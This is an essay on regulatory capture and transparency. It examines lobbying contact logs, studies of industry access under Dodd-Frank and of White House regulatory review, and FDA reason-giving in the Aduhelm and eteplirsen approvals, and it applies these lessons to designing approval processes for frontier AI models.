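The FCC now treats most of its rulemakings as "permit-but-disclose" proceedings. Outsiders may talk to officials privately, but they must then file a memorandum in the public docket that names everyone present and summarises the data and arguments they presented, rather than just listing the topics. Opponents can read it there alongside the written comments and respond before the FCC decides. But the lobbyist writes the memorandum, and has little reason to include an awkward question from an official or a hint about how the decision is going.

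The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), which reviews major draft rules before agencies issue them, keeps its own log of meetings and phone calls under Executive Order 12866 of 1993. Only the head of OIRA or a delegate may hear from outsiders about a rule under review, and OIRA must invite the agency that wrote the rule to any meeting. But the log need only give the subject of a conversation. OIRA also does not normally review approvals of individual products.

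Lobbying registers put the duty on companies and the people they hire.

| System | Who reports | How soon | What the report contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| US formal hearings | The official involved in a banned contact | No fixed deadline | Written messages, and the substance of oral ones |
| FCC permit-but-disclose | The outsider | Usually within two business days | Everyone present, data and arguments |
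| White House log | The regulatory office | No fixed deadline | Dates, names and subject |
| US Lobbying Disclosure Act | Lobbying firms and employers of lobbyists | Within 20 days of the end of each quarter | Issues, lobbyists, approximate spending, and the agency or house of Congress contacted |
| EU Transparency Register and meeting lists | Organisations file register entries; senior Commission officials publish meetings | Yearly for the register, two weeks for meetings | Aims and approximate spending; who met whom, when and on what subject |
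| Irish lobbying register | Lobbyists and many employers and associations | Within 21 days of the end of each four-month period | Officials contacted, subject, intended result and type of contact |

The Lobbying Disclosure Act would miss much of what matters in an approval. A quarterly report can show that a company lobbied the Department of Commerce about AI, but not the dates or the officials contacted. An employee counts as a lobbyist only if they make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least a fifth of their time for that client on lobbying. The Act covers contacts with political appointees and other very senior officials, but not with most career civil servants. A developer's engineer could therefore spend an afternoon persuading a government evaluator that a test was unfair without either of them appearing in the register.

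Ireland's register gives more detail about each contact, since it lists the official and the result the lobbyist wanted, and it includes informal conversations. It does not report spending, and it mostly covers politicians, their advisers and the top grades of the civil service. A contact may be more than four months old by the time a return is due, and the official may already have approved the product.

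In the EU, senior Commission officials generally may not meet unregistered lobbyists, which gives companies a reason to register. Since 2025, the duty to publish meetings has extended to all Commission managers and has included minutes. But the Commission's original 2014 rules excluded social and spontaneous encounters, as well as meetings that were part of an administrative procedure under EU law. If a law on AI approvals also excluded meetings held as part of administrative procedures, the log could omit the meetings it was meant to record.

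### What the logs revealed about access

The richest US records come from the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the financial crisis. Five financial agencies voluntarily began publishing records of their meetings about how to implement it. The Act's Volcker Rule limited banks' trading for their own profit and their investments in hedge funds, and left the agencies to define many of its terms.

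In *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"* (2013), the law professor Kimberly Krawiec counted the contacts over the roughly 15 months before the agencies proposed a text. Financial companies, their trade groups and their law firms accounted for 93.1% of them. Financial companies alone had 351 contacts, including 27 by JPMorgan Chase. Everyone who might have argued the other side had 31 in total, and 12 of those were by Paul Volcker, the two senators who had sponsored the rule, and their staffs.

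These figures count each organisation at a meeting separately, so a meeting with four organisations appears four times. This inflates the totals for both sides. Four of the five contacts that public interest groups and unions had with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) came from a single meeting with four unions. A crowded meeting is also worth less than a private one. The chief executive of Goldman Sachs met the SEC's chairman and two of her senior officials with no other company present, while all the public interest groups that met the derivatives regulator about the rule did so on the same day.

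Krawiec also used the logs and written comments to check whether parts of the industry opposed each other. Hedge funds mostly argued for narrow restrictions, though they might have welcomed limits on banks that competed with them. Large investors, who might have wanted protection from banks' conflicts of interest, hardly took part. An agency cannot count on rival companies to correct each other's evidence if their interests coincide.

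The imbalance continued after the proposal. The Sunlight Foundation's *What the banks’ three-year war on Dodd-Frank looks like* (2013) covered meetings on all Dodd-Frank topics at three agencies up to June 2013. Goldman Sachs attended 222 meetings and JPMorgan 207, a total of 429 attendances, compared with 287 for the 20 most active reform groups combined. The foundation's *Who met most with regulators to try to shape the Volcker Rule?* (2013) reported that 14 of the 20 most active organisations on that rule were financial institutions, and that the leading reform group attended 12 meetings.

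Industry dominated the White House meetings too, though less completely. *Behind Closed Doors at the White House*, by Rena Steinzor, Michael Patoka and James Goodwin (2011), examined 1,080 meetings held between October 2001 and June 2011. About 65% of the participants represented regulated industries, roughly five times the number from public interest groups. Officials defended the meetings by saying that an executive order required them to see anyone who asked. The Center for Progressive Reform, which published the study and wanted the office to stop meeting outsiders during its reviews, said that no order required this. Even if the office treated every request equally, an open-door policy would mostly help people who can afford a representative in Washington.

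These counts show who had the chance to explain their position, answer objections and follow up, which written comments alone would not reveal. They do not establish how many meetings each side should have had, because a bank that must rewrite its trading systems has more technical questions than a campaign group does.

### Did the meetings change anything?

Steinzor and her co-authors found that rules discussed at White House meetings were 29% more likely to change during review than other rules. This is weak evidence that the meetings caused the changes, because companies presumably ask for meetings about controversial rules, which reviewers might have changed anyway.

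*Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015), a more careful study, compared the drafts that agencies sent to the White House with the rules they eventually issued. It covered more than 1,500 rules and used a selection model, a statistical method that tries to allow for non-random samples. The text of rules changed more when there was more lobbying. Rules were also more likely to change when only business groups had lobbied, but there was no similar effect when only public interest groups had. The evidence on public interest groups is weak, since they lobbied alone in only a handful of cases.

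Simon Haeder and Susan Webb Yackee argue in *OIRA's Impact on Rulemaking* (2020), an essay in The Regulatory Review, that the timing of the changes makes it somewhat more credible that lobbying caused them. The president and the office have many chances to influence a draft before it arrives for review, so a late change is less likely to reflect their existing preferences. The argument is reasonable, but reviewers and lobbyists may still have independently disliked the same passage. A count of altered words also does not show whether a rule became weaker or better.

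In *Meetings, Comments, and the Distributive Politics of Rulemaking* (2020), the political scientist Brian Libgober used share prices to measure whether a decision was good for a company. He collected 904 meeting logs from the Federal Reserve and identified the minute when it announced each of 52 proposed rules and 37 final ones. He then compared companies that had met the Fed while it was developing a rule with their most similar competitors that had not.

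About half an hour after a proposal came out, the shares of companies that had met the Fed had risen by around half a standard deviation, which is the typical size of a share's movements over that length of time. Their closest competitors' shares rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation less. The difference was worth between $1.5 billion and $5 billion across the companies that had met the Fed, depending on the time since the announcement. Companies that commented on a proposal did no better after the final rule than their closest competitors that didn't comment.

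Libgober warns against treating the difference as the causal effect of a meeting, because companies that sought meetings may have differed from their competitors in ways he couldn't measure. The estimate could also be too low. PayPal and a smaller payment company, LevelUp, both benefited when the Fed decided that their businesses were not debit card networks. If PayPal's lobbying secured that decision, LevelUp gained from it without attending a meeting, and comparing the two would hide much of the effect.

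He argues that early meetings have an advantage because they reach officials who still have choices to make. By the time comments arrive, staff have spent months on a particular text. An AI regulator would probably also make its most important choices early, when it decides which tests to run and what result would count as a failure. A log that started with the formal application would miss the meetings about those choices.

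The share-price study cannot show whether the public lost, because investors might welcome a concession that weakened a necessary protection or one that removed a pointless cost. Together, the meeting studies are fairly good evidence that access is correlated with favourable outcomes, and weaker evidence that access caused them. None demonstrates capture under the test Carpenter and Moss propose.

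The logs also gave limited information. The Fed told all its staff, not only senior officials, to record their meetings, and its entries were the most detailed of the five agencies'. One entry from August 2010 lists 11 Fed employees, four people from Visa and two lawyers. It records that Visa presented a study of the costs of debit cards, and it attaches the non-confidential part of the handout. It omits what Visa asked for, how the staff responded, and the number of the rule the meeting concerned. Libgober could match only 770 of the 904 logs to a rule, partly by guessing from dates and key phrases. The CFTC, which regulates derivatives, published much less detail. Some entries on its *External Meetings* page list a trade association and a string of banks beside the words "Volcker Rule".

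### Does logging change behaviour?

These studies used logs to detect access. A researcher testing whether a log reduces access would need to know how often officials met companies before the log existed, but the Dodd-Frank agencies published no comparable records before 2010. There seems to be no good before-and-after study of private contacts at any regulator that introduced a log.

Banks kept meeting with the agencies despite the logs. JPMorgan attended over 200 meetings in three years, knowing that the agencies would publish each one. But it might have sought more meetings or spoken more bluntly without the logs. Most of the meetings were also legitimate, and a bank may not mind the public knowing that it has views on bank regulation. Publicity should have more effect on conduct that people would be embarrassed to defend, but they are also least likely to log that conduct.

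A fall in recorded meetings would also be hard to interpret, because the contacts may have moved to places the log doesn't cover. *The New York Times* reported in 2010 that White House officials had met lobbyists hundreds of times in nearby coffee shops, where the meetings did not appear in the White House's published visitor records. Some of them may have chosen the coffee shops for convenience, but a log that only covers meetings in a particular building is easy to avoid, even by accident.

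Lists of formal meetings also miss private messages. During the pandemic the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, exchanged texts with the head of Pfizer while the EU was negotiating to buy vaccines. The Commission later refused a journalist's request for the texts, saying it did not hold them. In 2025 the EU's General Court annulled that refusal because the Commission had not plausibly explained why it could not find them.

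People can also stop reporting without changing jobs. In 2013 the Center for Responsive Politics, which tracks money in US politics, found that 46% of lobbyists who had reported activity in 2011 but none in 2012 still worked for the same employer. Some may have stopped lobbying. Others could have spent less than a fifth of their time on it, the threshold for registration, or advised colleagues who made the calls. A register that records only who made the contact will omit the former official who arranged it.

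If officials must log a developer's calls, the developer can also avoid the log by asking a senator to call instead. Judge-Lord's research on rulemaking found that coalitions did better when more members of Congress joined them. A US lobbying report would show that the company had lobbied the Senate, but not which senator then called the agency. To close this gap, a regulator would have to log when politicians and other parts of government, as well as companies, contact it about a pending approval.

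Logging can also discourage people from giving the regulator useful information. An employee who wants to warn the regulator about a concealed test failure will not want their name on a public list, and a small laboratory may hesitate to criticise a company it hopes to work for if the meeting is logged. The Administrative Conference's worry about losing information therefore has some merit, but it is a better reason to protect particular sources than to leave the applicant's meetings out of the log.

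### How AI companies reach officials

Wei and colleagues asked experts which channels the AI industry uses to influence US policy. Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence through academia in 10, and information management, such as withholding facts about a model, in 9. The media and the social or intellectual status of people in the industry each came up in 7, and donations and gifts in only 4.

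A meeting log would record some advocacy but little of the other ways companies influence officials. Experts described private dinners and social events, including some dinners where the organisers stretched the limits on gifts. Others described industry funding for technical staff in government. A company can also work through a trade association, which may present its largest members' wishes as an industry consensus. An official who admires a famous chief executive, or who has accepted the industry's account of which risks matter, may favour the industry without any meeting.

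Most of the experts doubted that transparency requirements would be enough. One thought disclosing lobbyists' meetings would help slightly, and another considered the Lobbying Disclosure Act an example of effective, strictly enforced rules. The sample was not random, and the number of interviews that mention a channel doesn't measure how much influence passes through it.

Lobbying records at least show that industry is well represented. In 2023, industry employed 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington, according to a count that Wei and colleagues cite. In the EU that year, 77% of senior Commission officials' registered meetings about AI were with industry.

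A larger catalogue relies on press reports. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories, drawing on academic work and news coverage. They tested the list on 25 articles and then applied it to 75 more from Reuters, marking by hand each passage that fitted a mechanism. They found 249 instances in the 100 articles, which dated from around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in the UK, South Korea and France.

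The most common categories were attempts to shape the debate, such as arguing that regulation stifles innovation, and "elusion of law", the researchers' term for violations or contentious readings of laws in areas such as privacy and copyright. This is roughly what one would expect from news stories, where speeches and lawsuits are more visible than private conversations. Birhane and colleagues say that their study is descriptive and does not measure how far capture occurs, so the 249 instances should not be read as proven cases of capture. The study is mainly useful here as a checklist of conduct that a contact log would miss. In their summary of the work, the researchers also point to binding rules on how officials deal with companies, drawing on campaigns against the tobacco, drug and oil industries. Such rules would go further than disclosure.

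The drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which is meant to help developers comply with the AI Act, shows that a formally open process can still give unequal access. Nearly 1,000 participants could comment on successive drafts, but companies that provide the models were also invited to separate workshops with the independent experts leading the work. In April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that this gave the companies privileged access while other participants had far fewer chances to be heard. The Commission explained that the workshops were held because the providers would have to follow the code, and it promised to share minutes with all participants.

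The people who must carry out a safety test can use a meeting to explain why an instruction won't work, and they can use the same meeting to argue for a weaker test. Birhane and colleagues state that each draft diluted the code, but a weaker draft after a workshop does not prove that the workshop weakened it. Since the drafts were public, someone with minutes that recorded specific requests could check which requests preceded which changes. Minutes that recorded only "discussion of risk assessment" would not be detailed enough for this.

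### A log for model approvals

A log for approvals should let a reader trace a company's request from the conversation where it was made to the decision it may have affected. The example below is invented.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Case and model | Application 14, model version 3.2 |
| Stage | Before the application; test plan not yet final |
| Date, length and form | 4 March, 50 minutes, video call; two follow-up messages |
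| Who asked for it | The developer |
| People present | Names, roles and employers, any client they represented, and recent government jobs |
| What the outsider asked for | Remove one of four cyberattack tests, on the ground that it duplicates another |
| What officials said | They would ask an outside laboratory; no promise made |
| Papers and data | Two reports, with who produced and paid for each, and their docket numbers |
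| Withheld material | Six pages describing an attack method, with the legal ground for withholding them |
| What happened next | Test kept; link to the laboratory's advice |

The most important entry in a contact log is what was requested, and nearly all existing logs leave it out. This entry can be specific without being dangerous. For example, a regulator can publish that a developer asked to drop a cyberattack test without publishing how to carry out the attack.

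Testing a model may involve hundreds of messages a day between the developer and the regulator, and logging each one separately would make the important ones hard to find. Routine messages about access or software faults could go into an archive that auditors can search. Any communication about which tests to run, how to interpret a result or what conditions to impose should get its own public entry, whether it happened by phone, by text or over dinner. Staff will sometimes misclassify messages, so the auditors would need to sample the archive.

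The FCC's deadline of two business days seems about right, because objectors need to see a log entry before the decision. If early publication would expose an unfixed security flaw, the regulator could publish the date and participants at once and the substance later. The company and the official should each file an account, so that one may show what the other omitted. A knowing omission by the applicant should put its application at risk, as it can in a formal hearing.

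The log should also list the meetings the regulator refused. Otherwise, a reader who sees few entries for independent laboratories cannot tell whether officials refused to meet them or the laboratories never asked.

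## Do published reasons make an approval harder to bend?

A contact log can show that a developer asked a regulator to drop a test and that the regulator did so. Readers need the regulator's published reasons to judge whether this was sensible or a favour. Drug regulators have published their reasons for years, and their experience suggests that doing so makes questionable approvals much easier to spot but does not always make them harder to grant.

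### What a reason commits an official to

Suppose a regulator publicly explains that it approved a frontier model because independent testers spent 300 hours trying to bypass its safeguards and failed. Experts can then ask whether 300 hours was enough and whether the testers had the tools a real attacker would have. If the regulator later approves a rival model whose safeguards failed after 40 hours, it has to explain the difference or admit that it has lowered the standard. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argues in *Giving Reasons* (1995) that a reason is broader than the decision it supports, so an official who gives one makes a provisional commitment to treat similar cases the same way. An official who wants to favour one company would rather avoid that commitment.

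The effect of requiring reasons depends partly on when officials learn that they will have to give them. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed psychological research on people who expect to justify their judgments. People thought more self-critically if they knew beforehand that they would face a well-informed audience whose views they didn't know. People who had already committed themselves to a position tended to look for arguments to defend it. Much of this evidence comes from laboratory tasks, but it is a good reason to distrust a statement of reasons that staff write after their director has made the decision.

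### What a court can do with the reasons

In the US, an outsider can sometimes get a court to examine the reasons. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers v. State Farm* (1983), the road-safety agency had cancelled a requirement for airbags or automatic seatbelts in new cars because it expected manufacturers to install mostly automatic belts that people could detach, which might do little for safety. The US Supreme Court found this explanation inadequate. The agency had not considered that a detachable automatic belt protects people until they disconnect it, while a manual belt protects only those who fasten it. It also had not considered requiring airbags alone, or explained why it did not require belts that people could not detach. The transport department reconsidered and issued a new requirement in 1984.

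That case requires an agency to "examine the relevant data and articulate a satisfactory explanation for its action" (quoted in Pierce, 2026, *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making*). The explanation must connect the facts the agency found to the choice it made. An agency fails the test if, for example, it ignores an important part of the problem or its explanation contradicts its own evidence. But judges are not supposed to decide whether the choice was wise. According to Bolinder (2026), even an action that seems unwise should survive if the agency had legal authority for it, explained it, and connected it rationally to the purpose of the statute. A captured regulator with competent lawyers can often meet these requirements.

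Under *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), a regulator can't defend a decision in court with reasons it didn't rely on when it made the decision. The Securities and Exchange Commission had stopped a company's managers from profiting from shares they bought during its reorganisation, because it thought earlier court decisions about managers' duties required this. The Supreme Court read those decisions differently and refused to uphold the order for any reason the Commission had not relied on at the time. The Commission then reached the same result with a fuller explanation, which the Court accepted in 1947. Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott (1990) estimated that when courts sent decisions back to agencies, the challengers eventually obtained major changes in about 40% of cases. Winning in court can therefore change a decision, but often the agency keeps the decision and explains it better.

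Many approvals never reach a court. To sue in federal court, a challenger needs standing, which means showing that the decision caused them a concrete injury that the court could remedy. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a challenge by anti-abortion doctors to the FDA's looser conditions on the abortion pill mifepristone. The doctors did not prescribe the drug, and they could not show that the FDA's decision had injured them.

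A company whose product the regulator refuses has an obvious injury and can sue, but there may be nobody who can sue over an approval. A competitor might have standing because it would lose sales, but someone who fears that a new AI model will help criminals attack a hospital would probably struggle to show an injury in time. An official who worries about lawsuits therefore has more reason to approve than to refuse. A legislature could correct this by giving named groups a right to challenge approvals, although in US federal courts they would still need to show a concrete injury.

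### What drug regulators publish

Drug approval is the best-documented comparison, because regulators in the United States and Europe publish their scientific assessments of individual products. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses applications and advises the European Commission, which makes the final decision.

| Outcome | United States (FDA) | European Union (EMA) |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of a new drug | Reviewers' reports, a summary of disagreements, decision memoranda and correspondence | An assessment report, with the objections of committee members who disagreed |
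| Refusal | Usually nothing before 2025, unless the drug later won approval; now a redacted letter | The reasons and an assessment report |
| Withdrawn application | Nothing before 2025; now batches of past refusal letters | An assessment report, if the agency had written one |

US drug approval rules expose internal dissent unusually well. Under a 2007 law, the FDA must publish its file on a new active ingredient within 30 days of approving it. The file includes a summary of any disagreements within the review team and how officials resolved them. Managers may not alter a reviewer's scientific report once it is final, so a director who overrules a reviewer must do so in a separate document, which the public can read alongside the report.

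The FDA was much more secretive about refusals. It sends a company a "complete response letter" that lists what is wrong with the application, and for years it treated most of these letters as confidential. *The Confidential Reasons Drugs Are Rejected by the FDA* (Clinical Research News, 2015) contrasted this with the EMA, which has to publish its reasons. The public therefore learned about most US refusals from the companies, if at all.

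Peter Lurie and co-authors, who worked at the FDA and could read its complete response letters, compared them with the companies' press releases in a 2015 *BMJ* study. The study covered all 61 applications that first received such a letter between August 2008 and June 2013. They split the documents into separate statements and found that the press releases contained only 14% of the statements in the letters. *FDA study shows few public disclosures from complete response letters* (BioCentury, 2015) reports that companies issued no press release for 18% of the letters. Of the 32 letters that asked for a new trial of safety or effectiveness, 13 had no press release that mentioned the request. Seven letters reported higher death rates among patients who took the drug, but only one press release mentioned them.

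The 14% figure makes the companies look somewhat worse than they were, because a press release has to be short and the study counted trivial and serious omissions equally. The missing deaths are harder to excuse. *The many problems of the research enterprise* (Doshi, 2015) adds that none of the companies published the letter itself. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021), a later study by FDA staff, examined letters that turn an application away before full review. It found that applicants disclosed only 16 of 103 such letters and 5% of the reasons in them.

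The FDA changed its policy on publishing refusal letters in 2025. On 10 July it posted more than 200 of them and called this "radical transparency". But all of them concerned products that it had later approved, and *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy* (Wicks and Butler, 2025) pointed out that most were already in its public approval files. The more important change came on 4 September, when it released 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications, the first such letters that the public could read, according to *Radical Transparency, Act II* (Wicks and Butler, 2025). The FDA also promised to publish new letters promptly after sending them, with company names but without trade secrets, confidential commercial information or personal details. It expected the letters to help other developers avoid mistakes and to give investors fuller information.

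Publishing refusals should also help against capture, because readers can compare them with approvals. If a regulator refuses one company's drug for lack of a second trial but approves another's without one, readers can notice only if they can see both decisions. When a company wins approval after a refusal, readers can also check whether it fixed the problems listed in the refusal letter or merely persuaded officials to stop asking about them. If an AI regulator published only its approvals, readers couldn't make either comparison.

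### Aduhelm

The most revealing case is Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug that the FDA approved in June 2021. *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a staff report for the House Committee on Oversight and Reform and the Committee on Energy and Commerce, reconstructs the approval from more than 500,000 pages of documents. In March 2019 the manufacturer, Biogen, stopped two large trials after an independent analysis found that they were unlikely to succeed. The final data showed a benefit in one trial but not in the other, which had an identical design. At a conference in Philadelphia that spring, Biogen's head of research discussed the results with Billy Dunn, who ran the FDA's neuroscience office. In June the company and the agency agreed to analyse the data together.

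The FDA's statisticians were sceptical. In September 2019 one of them told colleagues that the evidence did not meet the standard for effectiveness. From about October the working group stopped inviting them. Before consulting its outside advisers in November 2020, the FDA wrote a joint briefing document with Biogen, a format it had used only nine times before, always for cancer drugs. The statisticians received a draft two or three days before the deadline for comments. FDA staff also asked Biogen to take a paragraph the agency had written and move it into the company's section, so the advisers read it as Biogen's.

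The FDA asked its advisers whether the successful trial could serve as the primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten of the 11 voted no, and one was uncertain. Five voted that Aduhelm reduced amyloid, the protein plaques that build up in patients' brains, and six were uncertain. But Dunn told the meeting that the FDA was not using amyloid as a substitute for evidence of benefit, and the FDA never asked the advisers whether it should.

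In April 2021 an internal expert council also gave unfavourable feedback. Within three weeks the FDA switched to accelerated approval. This route requires a company to show an effect that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients, and to confirm the benefit in a later trial. The FDA chose the reduction in amyloid as that effect, although its own 2018 guidance stated that there was no sufficiently reliable evidence for such a prediction. Officials told Biogen about the switch on 28 April. The public found out on 7 June, when the FDA announced the approval. Neither the outside advisers nor the internal council had considered approval on this basis.

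### What outsiders could see, and what they could not

The published file let outsiders see that the FDA's experts had split three ways. According to *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (HHS OIG, 2025), a review by the US health department's inspector general, the biostatistics office opposed any approval. The lead clinical reviewer and the clinical pharmacologists thought the evidence was good enough for traditional approval. The senior directors chose accelerated approval, and two of them wrote memoranda explaining why. The inspector general found no such memoranda for the other 23 drugs it examined. Outsiders could compare the directors' reasons with the statisticians' objections, the advisers' votes and the 2018 guidance.

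Other people then acted on what they had read. Three advisers resigned, and committee members kept contesting the decision in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, as the research news site Alzforum reported. Several large hospitals and insurers declined to provide or pay for the drug. In Europe, the EMA's committee recommended refusal in December 2021 and published its reasons. In April 2022, Medicare, which insures most older Americans, limited coverage to patients in approved studies. Aduhelm earned Biogen only $3 million in 2021, though the company had estimated that it would earn up to $18 billion a year at its peak. In 2024, Biogen announced that it would stop selling the drug.

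The high price, initially $56,000 a year, also put buyers off, so publication only partly explains their reluctance. Still, it was very useful that somebody other than the regulator could say no. AI has fewer such gatekeepers. Corporate customers and insurers might reject a model whose approval looked weak, but that would not protect people from someone else using it in an attack. If the developer had released the weights, nobody could withdraw them.

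The published file was much worse at showing how close the agency and the company had been. Its formal minutes mentioned a working group, and the joint briefing document was public, which probably helped the consumer group Public Citizen complain a month after the advisers met. The HHS OIG review found 13 meetings with Biogen in the file, only five of them from the year of joint analysis. The House committees counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive emails in that year, including more than 40 meetings of the working group. The participants left no official record of at least 66 calls and email exchanges. Biogen kept the records of many working group meetings and emailed them to the FDA. An internal FDA review revealed the exclusion of the statisticians and the details of the joint drafting, but the FDA had not released that review before the committees obtained it.

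It is much less clear that this was capture. The internal review found the early contacts appropriate given the need for a treatment, although it criticised the joint document, and both the FDA and Biogen defended their dealings when the House report came out, according to Good Morning America. Some of the evidence also doesn't fit well with the idea that Biogen pushed a reluctant regulator. The FDA proposed approving the drug for all Alzheimer's patients, while Biogen's own staff worried about the lack of data outside the early stages of the disease. Later trials of two other drugs that reduce amyloid confirmed a benefit to patients, which gives the directors' theory some support. It seems more likely that officials worked so closely with the company, and hoped so much for a treatment, that they stopped listening to their own critics. That is close to information capture, though meeting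 Carpenter and Moss's test would require more proof of what Biogen did to bring it about.

Publication prevented none of it, mainly because the FDA changed its reasons after the public part of the process and published the new ones only with the decision. A regulator could avoid this by publishing any change in its reasons and consulting its advisers again before it decides. The HHS inspector general recommended something weaker, that the FDA define when a new internal council must advise on accelerated approvals. The FDA disagreed, and the inspector general closed the recommendation unimplemented in May 2026. The FDA accepted and implemented the other recommendation, on keeping records of meetings with companies.

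### Reasons that lower the standard

Consistency with past decisions also means repeating the bad ones. In 2016 the FDA approved eteplirsen, a drug for a fatal muscle disease, although its review team thought the effect on a key protein was too small to predict a benefit. The head of the drug centre overruled the team, arguing partly that the company would otherwise lack the money to continue its research. The director of the office that had led the review formally disputed the approval, but the FDA's commissioner upheld it.

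The FDA then approved three similar drugs between 2019 and 2021, with reference to eteplirsen. The clinical reviewer for one of them saw no clear evidence that it met the legal standard, but felt bound by the earlier approvals. By 2024 eteplirsen's confirmatory trial, which its manufacturer had planned to complete in 2021, had still not shown whether the drug helped patients. Publishing reasons did not stop a director who was willing to defend them from approving eteplirsen, and the published reasons gave later companies a precedent to cite.

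These cases are not typical. The inspector general had concerns of this kind about three of the 24 accelerated approvals it examined, and it had chosen ten of the 24 because people it interviewed had found them troubling. But weak precedents may be a particular problem in approving frontier models, because developers will release many similar products in quick succession. A regulator could state that an exceptional approval sets no precedent, or make it expire unless the company produces better evidence.

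### Reasons written afterwards

A sceptic might reply that officials can always find reasons. Agencies reuse stock phrases, and a skilled drafter can make a decision seem to follow from the evidence. The FDA's reasons for approving Aduhelm were long and specific, but the agency found them only after its first basis for approval had failed.

Courts sometimes catch a false reason. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the government claimed that it wanted a citizenship question on the census to help enforce voting rights law. The Supreme Court rejected this explanation as contrived. The challengers had obtained emails and testimony showing that the commerce secretary wanted the question before he looked for a justification. The published statement alone would not have revealed this, which is a strong argument for keeping contact logs and internal records that an investigator can open.

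Clinical trials suggest a way to make after-the-fact reasoning harder. Researchers are supposed to choose their main measure of success before they see the results, because anyone who tries enough measures will eventually find a flattering one. The FDA considered analyses outside the companies' original plans for both Aduhelm and eteplirsen. An AI regulator could publish its pass mark, or deposit it with an outside body, before testing a model. It could still depart from that standard if something unexpected came up, but everyone would know it had done so.

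### Does explaining cause delay?

Officials who expect a lawsuit may try to answer every objection they can imagine, which takes time. Most of the evidence comes from general rules rather than individual approvals. The legal scholars Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst argued in *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990) that defeats in court had pushed the US road-safety agency away from setting new standards and towards recalling defective cars, which was easier to defend. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2012 that the workplace safety regulator took more than seven years on average to issue a standard, and named the demands of judicial review as one of several causes.

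In a 2010 study of federal rules, Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee found that agencies still issued many rules fairly quickly, and that additional procedures generally did not slow them down. They reached a similar conclusion in 2012 from rules issued between 1950 and 1990. Pierce replied in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (2012) that most rules are minor, and that the delay falls on the few important and controversial ones. He is probably right about the important rules, and counts of finished rules also leave out those that agencies never attempted.

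For approvals the danger seems smaller. The FDA publishes long reviews, yet it aims to decide most standard applications for new active ingredients within ten months of accepting them for review, and usually does. It can do this partly because company fees fund the reviewers. The reviewers would have to write their reports anyway, so publication mostly adds the work of removing confidential material. A regulator with only a few weeks to examine a frontier model could not produce reviews that long, but it could write five pages that give the standard, the main results, the strongest objection and the answer to it, and attach the testers' reports.

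### When being watched makes officials conform

In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005), the economist Andrea Prat models an expert who acts for someone else and wants to appear competent. In the model, the expert behaves better when observers can see the results of the expert's actions. When observers can see only the actions, the expert may ignore private evidence and do whatever people expect a competent expert to do.

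Suppose, for example, that 80% of new models are safe. Able officials always judge correctly, so they approve 80 models in 100 and refuse 20. Mediocre officials guess, so they approve 50 and refuse 50. If there are equal numbers of both, an observer who sees only an approval should put the chance that the official is able at 62% (80 out of 130). After a refusal, the chance is only 29% (20 out of 70). An official who sees signs of danger but cares about a reputation for ability will therefore be tempted to approve anyway. Once all officials do this, nobody can tell from the decisions which models are safe.

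The temptation weakens if observers can later see which models caused harm, because an able official in this example never approves a dangerous model. But nobody learns what a refused model would have done, so this check works only on mistaken approvals. If a famous developer has a good safety record, observers will expect an approval, and both the official's desire to look competent and the company's lobbying would favor one.

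The model is a better argument against publishing decisions without reasons than against publishing reasons, because the official in the example cannot show anyone the evidence. If a regulator refuses an AI model and publishes the failed test, or as much of it as is safe, observers have a better basis for judging the refusal than how unusual it is.

Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Prat later looked for these effects in real meetings. *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (2018) studies the committee that sets US interest rates. In 1993 its members learned that transcripts of their past meetings existed, and the Federal Reserve agreed to publish them with a five-year delay. The researchers used software to identify the topics in each speech before and after the change, and compared newer members, who have more reason to worry about their reputations, with experienced ones.

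They found evidence of both discipline and conformity. When the committee discussed the economy, newer members brought more figures and covered more topics, which suggests better preparation. When it discussed what to do about interest rates, they engaged less with their colleagues and stayed closer to the mainstream. To compare the two effects, the researchers measured how far each speaker's topics spread to other members. Newer members became more influential after 1993, which suggests that the discipline outweighed the conformity.

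That result is encouraging but indirect, because more influence over a conversation doesn't necessarily lead to a better decision. The members also expected their words to be read five years later, whereas a regulator's transcripts might reach the applicant within days. A junior reviewer who hoped to work for the applicant one day would then have good reason to stay quiet.

### Explaining decisions without exposing every discussion

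In *The Transparency President?* (2009), the legal scholar Cary Coglianese distinguishes two kinds of transparency. "Fishbowl transparency" lets the public watch officials at work, through open meetings and internal documents. "Reasoned transparency" requires officials to explain what they decided and why. Coglianese warns that too much fishbowl transparency can discourage frank discussion, and argues that governments should pay more attention to reasoned transparency.

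For approvals, this favours publishing finished work. A regulator should publish the standard before the tests begin. It should also publish each reviewer's signed report, the questions it put to advisers, the advisers' votes, the final reasons, and its past refusals. Dissenting reports should be included, since the statisticians' objections were among the most useful parts of the Aduhelm file. Early drafts and conversations among officials can stay private at first and perhaps be released after several years, as at the Federal Reserve. The regulator still needs to keep records of both, so an investigator can check whether the published reasons were the real ones. If it gives some reasons only in secret, someone with clearance has to be able to test those too.

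Contacts with the applicant should be public, because the privacy of internal deliberations is meant to let officials speak frankly, and a company is not an official. The Aduhelm working group blurred this distinction by including Biogen in the FDA's own analysis while the statisticians were left out. AI regulators may be tempted to do the same, since a developer's engineers will often understand the model better than anyone in government. If those engineers help interpret the test results, the regulator should have someone who did not take part in those discussions review the conclusions.

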